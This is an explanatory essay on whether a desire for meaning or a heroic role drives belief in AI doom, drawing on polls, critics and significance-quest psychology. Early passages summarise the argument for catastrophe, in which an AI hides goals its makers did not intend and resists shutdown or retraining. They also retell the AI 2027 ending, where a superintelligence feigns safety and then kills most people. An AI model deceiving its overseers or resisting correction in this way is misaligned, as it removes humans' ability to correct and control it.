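# Meaning, significance and heroic purpose as motives for believing in AI catastrophe

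## What is claimed when people say that AI doom gives its believers a purpose?

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The informal name is "AI doom", and people who think it likely are often called "doomers". Some critics attribute the belief to money, and others to too much science fiction. Another explanation is that the belief makes people's lives feel important. Believers can see themselves as living at the most dangerous moment in history, knowing something that most people have missed, and perhaps being able to help save everybody. Here, the "purpose hypothesis" means the claim that psychological rewards of this kind partly cause the belief, or keep it going.

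### The argument and the people who accept it

The case for expecting catastrophe starts from AI companies' stated aim of building systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task, including designing better AI. Engineers train such a system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may pursue something different from what they meant. A system that also plans, persuades and hacks better than people do would have reason to hide the difference and to resist being switched off or retrained, because it can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. Its makers then cannot correct their mistake and may not get a second try.

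*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives a vivid account of AI doom. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) retells one of its endings with open disbelief. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers think its goals are safe, brings cures and enormous wealth, then finds people in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker reports that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

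Many researchers give estimates that are lower but still worrying. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Campaigners give higher estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings gave rise to the rationalist community (an early source of warnings about AI), co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some company leaders share at least part of the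 worry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all called for slower development, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, used a stricter measure than concern and still found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. Only 6% of those who thought it likely put AI among their two most important issues, so about a quarter of the whole sample thought that AI could end humanity but ranked other issues above it.

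Those voters are evidence against the idea that purpose explains belief in general, because they hold the belief and there is no sign that they have a heroic role. The purpose hypothesis is more plausible for the much smaller group of people who give very high estimates of the risk or have rearranged their lives around it.

### How critics and one insider put the charge

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, wrote a letter to readers, *Existential Risk?*, in response to a one-sentence public statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another eminent AI scientist, had signed the statement. Ng respected them both but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. A later letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, offers a list of incentives to explain why well-informed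 people thought otherwise.

Most of the list is commercial. Large companies want rules that burden their competitors, founders want investors to think their product immensely powerful, and frightening talk is cheap publicity. Two items come closer to purpose. Fear lets a person "play savior", and Ng had watched people begin with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist. Even the savior item is ambiguous, though. Ng's examples are a company that advertises its own AI as the safe one and a legislator who promises protection. Both have a reason to *say* that AI may kill everyone, and one can say it without believing it. Ng also concedes that the motives of any particular person are hard to guess, and prefers to argue about policies on their merits. (Whether a motive counts against a belief at all is a separate problem.)

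The science journalist Adam Becker comes closer to the purpose hypothesis, but he is describing people who promise paradise rather than people who predict doom. In the Truthdig interview *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, he explains why technology billionaires accept ideas about space colonies and immortality that he finds ridiculous. He says the ideas excuse what the billionaires already want to do, make the world simple, and give "a sense of direction and meaning". They also let a rich man see himself as "the hero of the story of humanity".

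Becker makes a separate argument about people who warn of AI doom, which Russell P. Johnson, a scholar of religion at the University of Chicago, reports in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. Becker holds that those who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as those who predict salvation, and that even a book as bleak as Yudkowsky's feeds a "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation". This claim is about whom the warnings help, so it could be true of someone who got no meaning from warning anybody. It would support the purpose hypothesis only if doomers also drew the same heroic self-image from the fantasy as the billionaires do, and Johnson does not report Becker as showing that. Johnson adds a psychological link from religion. Some believers find talk of the end times reassuring because they are on the side of the God who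 can bring them about, though it is less clear whose side an AI doomer is on.

A gentler version of the charge comes from inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good and has many members working on AI risk. One participant has told fellow members that many recruits come from strict religious backgrounds, including evangelical, Mormon and Orthodox Jewish ones. In this person's view, educated secular circles offer such people little shared meaning, and a story that can end only in salvation or destruction relieves their uncertainty. The writer left open whether AI risk deserves the work and was more worried about brilliant 23-year-olds heading for a crash. This is one person's impression, not based on a count of recruits, but it lacks the suspicion of fraud common in outside criticism.

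The suspicion that these warnings are marketing is separate from the purpose hypothesis, which concerns people who mean what they say. In a Politico poll reported by The Express Tribune, about half of American adults thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing. Alexander counters the marketing explanation by noting that these leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. This is a good reply to the marketing charge, but it does not count against the purpose hypothesis, because a person can want to matter long before having anything to sell.

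### Four things the claim could mean

"People believe in AI doom because it gives them a purpose" is at least four causal claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. An invented example makes them easier to tell apart. Wendy is 24, has a chemistry degree, tests paint for a living and is bored. One evening she reads *AI 2027*, and within a few months she thinks that AI will probably kill everyone.

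Perhaps boredom helped persuade Wendy. She wanted to matter, and because the argument gave her a way to, she may have judged its weak points less harshly than a contented person would have. This is the boldest of the four claims, since it makes purpose a cause of *adopting* the belief. To test it, researchers could measure how strongly a few thousand students wish to matter, wait until some of them encounter the argument, and see whether the wish predicts who is convinced. They would have to account for the possibility that restless students read more about AI.

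An experiment could test this more directly. It would give three groups the same case for AI catastrophe with different endings: readers like them can help prevent it, specialists are handling it and need no help, or nobody can do anything. People may well reject a threat they can do nothing about, so if the first group believed more than the last, that might show only that hope makes bad news easier to accept. Comparing the first two groups would be more informative, because both have hope but only the first has a role. If both groups gave the same estimates of the danger, that would count against adoption, as would a long study in which contented students came to believe as often as bored ones. Even a clear difference between the groups would be a small shift over one afternoon, which is very different from what happened to Wendy.

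Five years later, Wendy works for an AI safety charity in Berkeley, and her partner and most of her friends are in the field. New experiments suggest that AI systems are easier to correct than she had feared, but she finds a flaw in every experiment. Whatever first convinced her, purpose may now be keeping her from changing her mind. Ng's description of people who receive praise and double down fits this claim. His other mechanism, commitment and consistency bias (the tendency to stick to what one has already said), fits poorly, because it would affect someone who got no meaning from the belief just as much.

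If purpose does sustain the belief, people in Wendy's position should raise their estimates quickly after alarming results and lower them slowly after reassuring ones. The gap should be wider for them than for equally well-informed people whose jobs and friendships do not depend on whether the risk is high. If they lower their estimates as readily as anyone else, that would count against the claim.

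Insiders who quit in protest are a poor test of whether people believe in AI doom because it gives them a purpose. Lichtenberg describes Hinton leaving Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that the companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Both gave up a job and kept the belief, which is hard to reconcile with the cruder claims that money explains it. But someone who resigns in protest gains a larger role by leaving, and Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. A fairer comparison would be between people who stay in the field and people who leave for unrelated reasons, such as a sick parent or a better salary, with everyone's estimates of the risk recorded before and after. Otherwise one cannot tell whether leaving changed people's beliefs or a loss of belief led them to leave.

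Suppose Wendy has a brother, Colin, who read the same scenario and reached the same estimate but still sells insurance. A desire for purpose may explain why only Wendy moved to Berkeley, even if it changed neither one's opinion. In this version of the claim, the desire determines who joins the field and who stays. It could well have this effect, since belief evidently does not move most people to act, as shown by the voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher. This is also the version most likely to mislead an outsider. A journalist who visits the charity meets many people who long to matter and expect catastrophe, but does not meet people like Colin, who expect it without the longing. The journalist may therefore conclude that the longing produced the expectation.

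One could test this claim by comparing people who hold the same estimate but differ in what they did about it. If those who joined and stayed had a stronger wish for meaning beforehand, then purpose affects who joins and stays. The claim fails if they differ mainly in programming skill, savings or whether a friend was hiring. It would also help to compare them with people in other vocations. Nurses and climate campaigners may score just as high on the wish for meaning, in which case the effect is real but not specific to AI doom. The effective altruist's remark about religious upbringings mixes this claim with the first one, because it concerns both who joins the movement and what draws them to the story once they are there.

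The belief may also come first and lead to the sense of purpose. Suppose Wendy was happy testing paint. A colleague showed her the argument, she spent a winter looking for a flaw in it, failed, and changed jobs. Her days began to feel important only then, because she was spending them on something she thought urgent. Purpose is a by-product here, as it may be for a doctor in an epidemic. If this explanation is right, a person's sense of purpose should rise after they form the belief, perhaps only once they start work on the problem, and their estimate of the risk should stay the same if they lose that purpose, say after a layoff. Evidence that a wish to matter came first and predicted the belief would count against this explanation.

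Meaning that starts as a by-product of a belief can later help sustain it. Wendy may reach her belief by honest checking, come to depend on the meaning it brings, and five years later be looking for reasons to dismiss good news. A survey showing that worried people feel more purpose than others would do little to distinguish between the four, since any of them could produce that result.

### Wanting the role and wanting the catastrophe

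Some critics go further and suggest that people want the disaster itself. In *We Want AI to Kill Us All*, Rensin (2026) says that we long for an all-knowing judge to punish us, a role once filled by God and by aliens and now by AI. Drawing on Freud and clinical writing about suicide, Rensin interprets Altman's talk of an unimaginably good best case and a worst case of "lights out for all of us" as a kind of suicidal thinking. Rensin adds that people usually deny such fantasies, which makes the claim very hard to test because both admitting and denying them would be consistent with it.

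The title of Solnit (2026), *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, makes a similar accusation against the industry, but the resignation post that Solnit quotes at length describes something different. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express fear in private. People can take a terrible risk without wanting the disaster to happen.

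The purpose hypothesis does not require believers to want a catastrophe. A lifeguard who loves the work does not want anyone to drown, though she may want the sea to be dangerous enough to need a lifeguard. Believers may also want to have been right. Johnson's commentary mentions Christians who greet signs of the predicted end with "a certain grim satisfaction". Anyone who has made an unpopular forecast can feel this, even if they had no part in trying to prevent what they predicted.

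Wendy's reaction to good news would help to show whether she wants the catastrophe or the role. If a laboratory she had never heard of published a method that made AI systems reliably correctable, a person who wanted the catastrophe would hope that the method failed. If Wendy wants the role, she would be relieved that everyone will live but a little disappointed later that day, and she might catch herself looking for reasons why the method could not work. Proof that there had never been any danger would be even harder on her, because her five years in Berkeley would lose their purpose too.

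## Who expects the world to end, and what else is true of them?

Wendy is invented, but surveys have found many real people who expect the world to end soon. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) reports on six pilot studies and a main survey of 1,409 American adults, which together questioned more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. In the main survey, 28.9% agreed that the world would end within their lifetime (Felton, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, 2026). The researchers recruited from six religious groups, including evangelical Protestants, Muslims and people with no religion, so the sample may not mirror the country. Still, 29% to 39% of Americans tell national pollsters that they are living in the end times, according to *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (StudyFinds, 2026).

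People who expect the world to end mean different things by it. Billet told the broadcaster DW, in *American apocalypse* (2026), that some mean human extinction, others a collapse or transformation of civilisation that may lead to a utopia, and others a comet destroying the Earth. People have sounded less alarmed when asked only about extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) cites two surveys in which a slight majority thought humanity would never go extinct, and most of the others thought it would take at least 500 years. But in an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports. That is about twice the share in the poll of registered voters that Jain described.

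It is hard to know how seriously people mean such answers. In May 2012, one in seven people in a worldwide Ipsos poll said that the end was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), a post on a University of Oxford blog, points out that few of these people seem to have lost sleep or taken out big loans they never expected to repay. The post suggests that people can enjoy a prediction of doom without believing it, and contrasts them with climate scientists, whose behaviour fits their warnings. If behaviour is the test of belief, Wendy counts as a believer because she moved to Berkeley, but many of YouGov's 53% may not.

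### Five beliefs about the end

Earlier research mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet and colleagues also asked who or what would cause it, whether people thought they could influence it, and whether it would be good or bad. They then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, which meant spending 10% of the country's GDP, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

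| Belief about the end of the world | How people who held it more strongly responded to global risks |
|---|---|
| It is close | Saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Gave less support to extreme action |
| I have some control over it | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |
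| It will be a good thing | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |

The last row puzzled the researchers, since people who welcome the end might be expected to let it come. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not explain it. The first row counts against the idea that people who expect the end stop caring about the future, as UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* notes. (Supporting drastic action in a survey costs nothing, however.)

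Together these beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds. Those are respectable figures for a survey of attitudes, though other factors must account for most of the variation. Demographics were weaker predictors of the beliefs themselves. Younger people generally held them more strongly, but income and politics each explained less than 6% of the variation, and gender less than 2%.

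The results for technological risk are only loosely about AI, because that category combined AI with disinformation. End-of-world beliefs predicted responses to all five risk categories, including technology, but the results don't distinguish people alarmed by superintelligence from people alarmed by fake news. The 1,409 participants were also divided among the five categories, which left about 280 in each.

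The religious differences matter more for the purpose hypothesis. Nonreligious participants thought the end was further away than religious ones did, and they did not see it as good, but they were about as likely as anyone else to think that humans could cause it. A secular person who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years is therefore unusual among secular people. Like evangelicals, such a person thinks time is short, but expects neither a divine plan nor a happy ending, so findings about people awaiting the Rapture may not apply to AI doomers.

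### Whether a role makes the threat easier to bear

The questions about personal control come closest to testing the purpose hypothesis, because someone who believes they have a heroic role presumably thinks their actions can affect the outcome. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. He took this as evidence that such beliefs help people cope with an uncertain world.

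Billet's survey suggests this but does not show it. Participants were asked how much harm from a risk they would accept, not how much the risk upset them, and people can accept a risk because they are calm, reckless or resigned. The survey also measured everything at about the same time, so confidence may explain both why people feel in control and why they accept risk. Researchers could test Billet's remark directly by measuring distress and checking whether people who feel more in control are less distressed, particularly among those who expect a utopia.

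Even if Billet is right about coping, the comfort may only be a by-product of the belief. AI doom also lacks the utopia he describes, because extinction leaves nobody to enjoy one. Some people who fear AI hope for a wonderful future if the catastrophe can be prevented, and working to prevent it would give them a role and a happy ending. But that comfort depends on thinking prevention is likely to work, so the people who are surest of doom should get the least of it.

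### Anxious people and AI

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano studied what sort of person dislikes or fears AI. They surveyed 402 American residents in June 2023, some of whom first spent at least ten minutes with a chatbot. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". According to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse*, lonelier and more neurotic people (those more prone to worry and low mood) were more pessimistic about AI's large-scale effects. Agreeable people and those with good "social health", a combination of sociability, social competence and self-esteem, were more optimistic. Hedrih gives the direction of these links but not their strength, so they could be slight.

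This looks more like distress than a search for meaning. Neurotic people worry about many things, and a lonely person can think badly of AI without wanting to save anyone from it. But loneliness and low self-esteem might also strengthen a person's wish to matter, which is roughly what significance-quest theory predicts. Guingrich and Graziano did not measure people's sense of meaning or their wish to matter, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. If a search for meaning contributes to the belief, people who are searching should think catastrophe more likely than equally neurotic people who are not.

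Asking for a probability would also help, since a calm person and an anxious one can both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. In *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025), 664 engineering students gave probabilities that split sharply between low and high. The two groups differed in socioeconomic status but not significantly in gender or department. The result gives no evidence that purpose is a motive, but the researchers did not set out to look for any.

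### What experts have read and what they argue about

Experts may disagree about AI risk because of what they have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. He asked how well they knew ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to keep itself running. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The better people knew it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation).

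The difference was starker between experts with more and less knowledge of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the idea fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, the desire for purpose explains less of the worry, because the people who worry may just have read the arguments. But worry can also lead to reading. Someone who longs for a heroic role might read all the literature, and would probably get further into it than someone who finds the subject silly. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, and most of those came through the Cambridge fellowship on which Field ran the survey. They would know the vocabulary and share the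 concern whether the reading or the worry came first. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in the subject may have been more willing to do so.

Field also ran a small experiment that avoids part of this problem. He randomly gave participants one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed after any of them. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, and one short passage is a poor substitute for wider reading, but the experiment found no sign that experts convert after an evening's reading, as Wendy began to.

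In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026, classifying each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. They then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the premises where each pair first diverged. On average, 40% of these premises were about cause and effect and 26% were forecasts. Only 19% were about current facts and 11% about values.

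One pair was the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for defences to keep up, whereas Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a system that keeps changing itself, and that a single failure could be impossible to recover from.

On the surface, this is a disagreement about how a technology will behave. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argue as they do, and people do not state a wish to matter as a premise when they argue on a podcast. If such a wish does influence people, it could most easily affect forecasts about machines that do not exist yet, because there is less evidence to correct it. The same is true of an optimist's wish to have built something wonderful.

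### The question that surveys have not asked

No published survey seems to have measured, in the same people, both how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how much meaning they find in life or how much they want to matter. Even a simple survey could provide evidence against the claim that a desire for meaning draws people to the belief, if it found that people with high estimates wanted meaning no more than anyone else. It could not prove that the desire causes the belief, for the reasons Wendy's case illustrates.

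The closest evidence concerns belief in the apocalypse in general, rather than AI in particular. Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge (2019), in *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs*, ran two experiments on American undergraduates. In the first, with 141 students, they threatened some students' sense of meaning and strengthened others', then asked how far an article about the apocalypse had convinced them that a world-ending event might happen in their lifetime. The threat made students who found little meaning in life more inclined to believe that such an event might happen, but it did not have this effect on students who found plenty. This fits the idea that a lack of purpose makes people readier to accept predictions of doom.

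In the second experiment, with 206 students, Kaslon and colleagues expected a threat to meaning to push cynical students towards the beliefs of doomsday preppers, such as the idea that people should stockpile guns for the collapse of society. The threat had no significant effect on cynical students, but it did make the least cynical students reject those beliefs more firmly, as the researchers had also predicted. Answers to the questions about belief were only weakly related to one another in both experiments, especially the second, and effects that appear only in part of a small sample often disappear when somebody repeats the study. The researchers wanted a larger study, with the analysis planned in advance.

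## Does the wish to matter draw people to causes and beliefs?

Kaslon and colleagues found that a threat to meaning made some students more ready to believe in the apocalypse, but their experiment did not show why. Significance-quest theory offers one explanation. Psychologists have used it mainly to study violent extremism, though it is meant to cover almost every kind of striving for respect.

Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues (2022), in *Significance-Quest Theory*, define the quest for significance as the desire to matter and to have worth in the eyes of people whose good opinion one wants. They distinguish this from self-esteem, since a suffragette might have thought very well of herself while her society gave her little respect. The quest also differs from wanting an interesting life, so the theory would apply to Wendy only if, besides being bored, she felt that she did not count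 for much with people who mattered to her.

### How the theory works

According to Kruglanski and colleagues, everyone has this need, though its strength varies with genes, upbringing and culture. Like hunger, it is inactive most of the time and affects what people do only when it becomes stronger than their other concerns. Losing significance through failure, rejection or humiliation can activate it. So can the threat of such a loss, or a chance to gain significance, for example by doing something heroic in front of people one admires.

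When the need to matter is activated, people still have to learn how to satisfy it. They know without being taught that they should eat when hungry, but not whether a doctorate, a medal or a month of fasting will earn respect. They learn this from what the theory calls a narrative, a shared account of which acts and qualities deserve admiration. The people who share the narrative are the network. They assure one another that it is true, give status to those who live up to it, and tend to reject members who depart from it. Need, narrative and network together make up the "3N model".

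People should then feel proud when they do what the narrative recommends and humiliated when they fail, and those who fail may try another route to respect. If the need to matter outweighs everything else, people may give up money, safety or their families for it. Kruglanski and colleagues retell an interview with a young Iraqi militant who had volunteered as a suicide bomber. He said the happiest day of his life was the day he learned that he had made the list.

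A book by Kruglanski and the journalist Dan Raviv extends the theory from actions to beliefs. When social change or personal trouble threatens people's significance, they may turn to conspiracy theories that make them feel "in the know", according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Psychology Researcher's New Book Explains Why People Turn to Conspiracy Theories*. Believing in AI doom could offer a similar reward, even to people who do nothing about AI.

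The theory easily fits belief in AI doom, but it also fits almost everything else, because Kruglanski and colleagues treat competence, belonging, independence and even the fear of death as aspects of a single quest for significance, which either a loss or an opportunity can activate. Geoffrey Hinton was already one of the most admired people in his field when he left Google to warn about AI, so he hardly lacked significance. A defender of the theory could reply that the chance to warn humanity offered him even more. If the theory can explain both a humiliated graduate and a celebrated professor, examples like these cannot test it, but experiments can, because they show whether a setback changes what people think or do.

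### What setbacks do to people in experiments

Kruglanski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dutch adults rated how much their family and friends valued volunteering. The researchers then frustrated some participants' pursuit of a goal. Among people whose family and friends valued volunteering, the frustrated participants were the most willing to volunteer to help refugees. In a similar American experiment, participants read about the war in Syria and were told either that college-educated Americans supported military intervention there or that they opposed it. Frustration moved participants towards whichever view they had heard was the norm. In another experiment, students who remembered being humiliated endorsed their own political side more strongly, whether they were Democrats or Republicans.

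In all three experiments, a setback made people more loyal to values that they already held or that people like them shared, and did not convert anyone to a strange new idea. This counts somewhat against the suggestion that wounded pride turns people into AI doomers. If Wendy's friends think that AI doom is silly, the theory implies that humiliation would push her closer to them and further from the belief. The results fit better with the claim that purpose *sustains* the belief. Five years later, when nearly everyone Wendy knows works on AI safety, a bad year might well make her more committed to the belief.

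Resta, Ellenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Ambition and extreme behavior*, tested whether unfair treatment makes people more willing to sacrifice themselves. They measured the ambition of 193 Italian adults, then randomly assigned some to write about three occasions when others got opportunities or rewards that they felt they deserved. The rest wrote about their last meal, a restaurant and a typical day. Everyone then named a goal dear to them and rated statements about what they would give up for it, such as that they would pursue it even if their loved ones rejected them.

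Remembering unfair treatment had no overall effect on willingness to sacrifice, but it strengthened the link between that willingness and ambition. Among participants who had written about unfairness, each extra point on the five-point ambition scale was associated with about 0.7 points more willingness on a seven-point scale. Among the others, the increase was about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Since average willingness did not change, the least ambitious participants must have become, if anything, slightly less willing to sacrifice. The statistical evidence that the link differed between the two groups was only moderate (p = 0.036), but a survey of 299 Americans had found a similar pattern.

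Other researchers have found a more general effect. In one of the six studies in *The Quest for Significance Motivates Self-Sacrifice* (2016), Dugas, Bélanger and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice themselves for a cause after failing at something important than after failing at something trivial. In *On Sin and Sacrifice* (2019), Bélanger, Kruglanski and Kessels showed religious people either erotic or neutral pictures. Those who saw the erotic ones felt more sexual guilt, and people who felt guiltier were more willing to make sacrifices. It's unclear why a setback affected people in general in these studies but only ambitious people in the Italian one, though being passed over may be milder than failing or sinning. These studies measured only what participants said they would give up.

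Kruglanski and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have neglected what happens when people see a chance to gain significance. In one experiment they cite, participants who wrote about a personal hero reported a stronger wish to matter than other participants did. This side of the theory may be the more relevant one here, because people who encounter the case for AI catastrophe need not have suffered any humiliation, and helping to save everyone is about as large a gain in significance as anyone could be offered.

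### How strong the links are

*Significance Quest* (Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues, 2024) combined 42 studies of the 3N model and violent extremism. Extremism was strongly linked to the quest for significance, which means actively seeking it, and moderately linked to narrative and network. It was only weakly linked to the need for significance, the sense of having lost or lacked it that is supposed to set off the quest. The size of the links depended on how researchers measured or manipulated these factors.

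That dependence is a serious weakness, because researchers have measured them in very different ways. *The significance quest theory and the 3N model* (Da Silva, Amadio and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 84 studies. Of these, 74 had findings that supported the theory's predictions and 29 had findings that contradicted them, so some must have had both. Contradictions were especially common for the link between losing significance and extremism, which a story about an embittered graduate depends on. The evidence that people who seek significance also adopt a radical narrative was more consistent.

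Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, combined 75 samples with 30,082 participants and found no overall link between extremism and a set of needs from several theories, including belonging, self-esteem, reputation and self-actualisation. When they separated wanting a need met from having it met, wanting had a correlation of 0.21 with extremism and having had a correlation of -0.09. Wanting therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in extremism, and having for less than 1%. The links also varied with the cause, from positive for Islamist extremism to negative for the far left, so a reliable result about one kind of extremism may not apply to another, let alone to AI safety.

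The quest for significance is also not among the strongest known predictors of willingness to use violence. In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) took the 12 strongest predictors from an earlier meta-analysis and compared them in 10,407 people from 40 countries. The quest for significance was not among the 12. The three that held up best were finding moral excuses for violence, feeling that one's group suffers discrimination, and obsessive passion, a rigid commitment in which the cause seems to control the person. The first two have no obvious bearing on how likely someone thinks it is that AI will kill everyone, though a critic might recognise obsessive passion in some AI doomers.

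Research on conspiracy theories is a closer comparison, because it concerns what people believe rather than what they would do. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies with a total of 137,406 participants. Belief in conspiracy theories had a correlation of 0.14 with the motive to understand things and be certain of them, 0.16 with the motive to feel secure, and 0.16 with the motive to think well of oneself and one's group. The links were weaker but still detectable in experiments, which suggests that the motives cause some of the belief but that the correlations overstate how much.

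A correlation of 0.16 is small. Among the half of people with the stronger motive, roughly 55% would hold conspiracy beliefs more strongly than the typical person, compared with 45% of the other half. Results also varied a lot between studies. If the wish to matter affects belief in AI doom to a similar degree, its influence would be real but would explain almost none of the differences between people. The comparison with conspiracy beliefs is loose, because conspiracy theories are about people plotting in secret, whereas AI companies announce what they are trying to build, and the case for catastrophe does not require anyone to have bad intentions.

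### Wendy after a rejection

Suppose Wendy took the job testing paint only after every doctoral programme she applied to rejected her. Her friends from university are becoming scientists, and she has started making excuses not to see them. According to significance-quest theory, the rejections have activated her need to matter, and because chemistry now seems closed to her, she should be open to another way of earning respect.

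Wendy reads *AI 2027* and joins an online group that discusses it. Its members think the next few years may decide humanity's future, and they admire people who leave good careers to work on the problem. She posts a long criticism of a safety proposal. A researcher she has heard of calls it excellent, and she rereads the comment several times that evening. The group has given her both a narrative and a network, and she begins applying for jobs in Berkeley.

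The theory predicts much of this. Wendy should be more willing to take up a demanding cause than she was before the rejections, particularly if she is ambitious. What she does for the cause should depend on what the group admires, so she would learn to program if its heroes were engineers and march if they were protesters. The group's praise should make her feel that she matters. If every AI safety organisation also turned her down, she should eventually look for significance elsewhere.

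But the theory does not explain why she chose AI. A church, a climate campaign, the army or a second attempt at chemistry could all have restored her standing. Work by Ellenberg, one of Kruglanski's doctoral students, suggests that a strong need may even make the choice *harder* to predict. *The Socio-Ideological Means Model of Radicalization* (2025) reports eight studies with 1,540 participants, several of them about whether people would vote in the 2024 American election or boycott it. Participants read an argument for one option and learned that people who shared their political concerns favoured the other. The aim was to find out when people follow the argument and when they follow the group, but the results supported none of the planned hypotheses.

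Looking through the results afterwards, Ellenberg noticed that more ambitious people said they were likely to vote and also likely to boycott, although nobody can do both. Ellenberg proposes that as the need for significance grows, people become willing to consider a wider range of causes, including ones that contradict each other. Alternatively, ambitious people may give higher answers to any question about taking action. If Ellenberg is right, how badly someone wants to matter would help us predict whether they will join a cause, but not which one.

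Something else must then have led her to AI. She may have had a friend in the field, or happened to read *AI 2027* at the right time. She may also have found the argument convincing. Significance-quest theory does not cover the quality of arguments, though that is presumably one reason people accept some and reject others.

The order of events is also a problem for the theory, because Wendy began to believe on the evening she read the scenario, before anyone had praised her for it. Most people at the paint company would probably have thought her odd if she had announced that AI was about to kill everyone, so she might have lost some of their respect at first. Ellenberg's version of the theory can explain this because it allows a network to be imaginary, online or in the future, and Wendy might have pictured the people who would one day admire her. But with a definition this broad, it is hard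 to see how anyone could lack a network, so the claim that people need one is almost impossible to test.

A better test would compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off at doctoral programmes that admit by rank. The two groups are likely to be similar in ability and ambition, but only one was rejected. A year later, researchers could give both groups the same argument for expecting an AI catastrophe. If the rejected applicants thought catastrophe more likely, that would be good evidence that a setback affects belief. If both groups gave the same probability but the rejected applicants were keener to work on the problem, that would suggest the setback affects who joins the field without changing what they believe.

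### The same motive in kidney donors and volunteers

People who want to matter can do so in respectable ways, such as making sacrifices for others. Dakin, Laham and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for meaning is associated with costly prosociality*, asked 196 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "I am seeking a purpose or mission for my life". Those who agreed more strongly were somewhat more willing to donate a kidney (a correlation of 0.16) and to die to save a group of people, chimpanzees or redwood trees (0.14). In a later study of 370 people, those searching for meaning reported having recently made more sacrifices for others. These are correlations, and searching for meaning is not quite the same as wanting respect. Still, the correlation with willingness to donate a kidney is as large as those Biddlestone and colleagues found for conspiracy beliefs.

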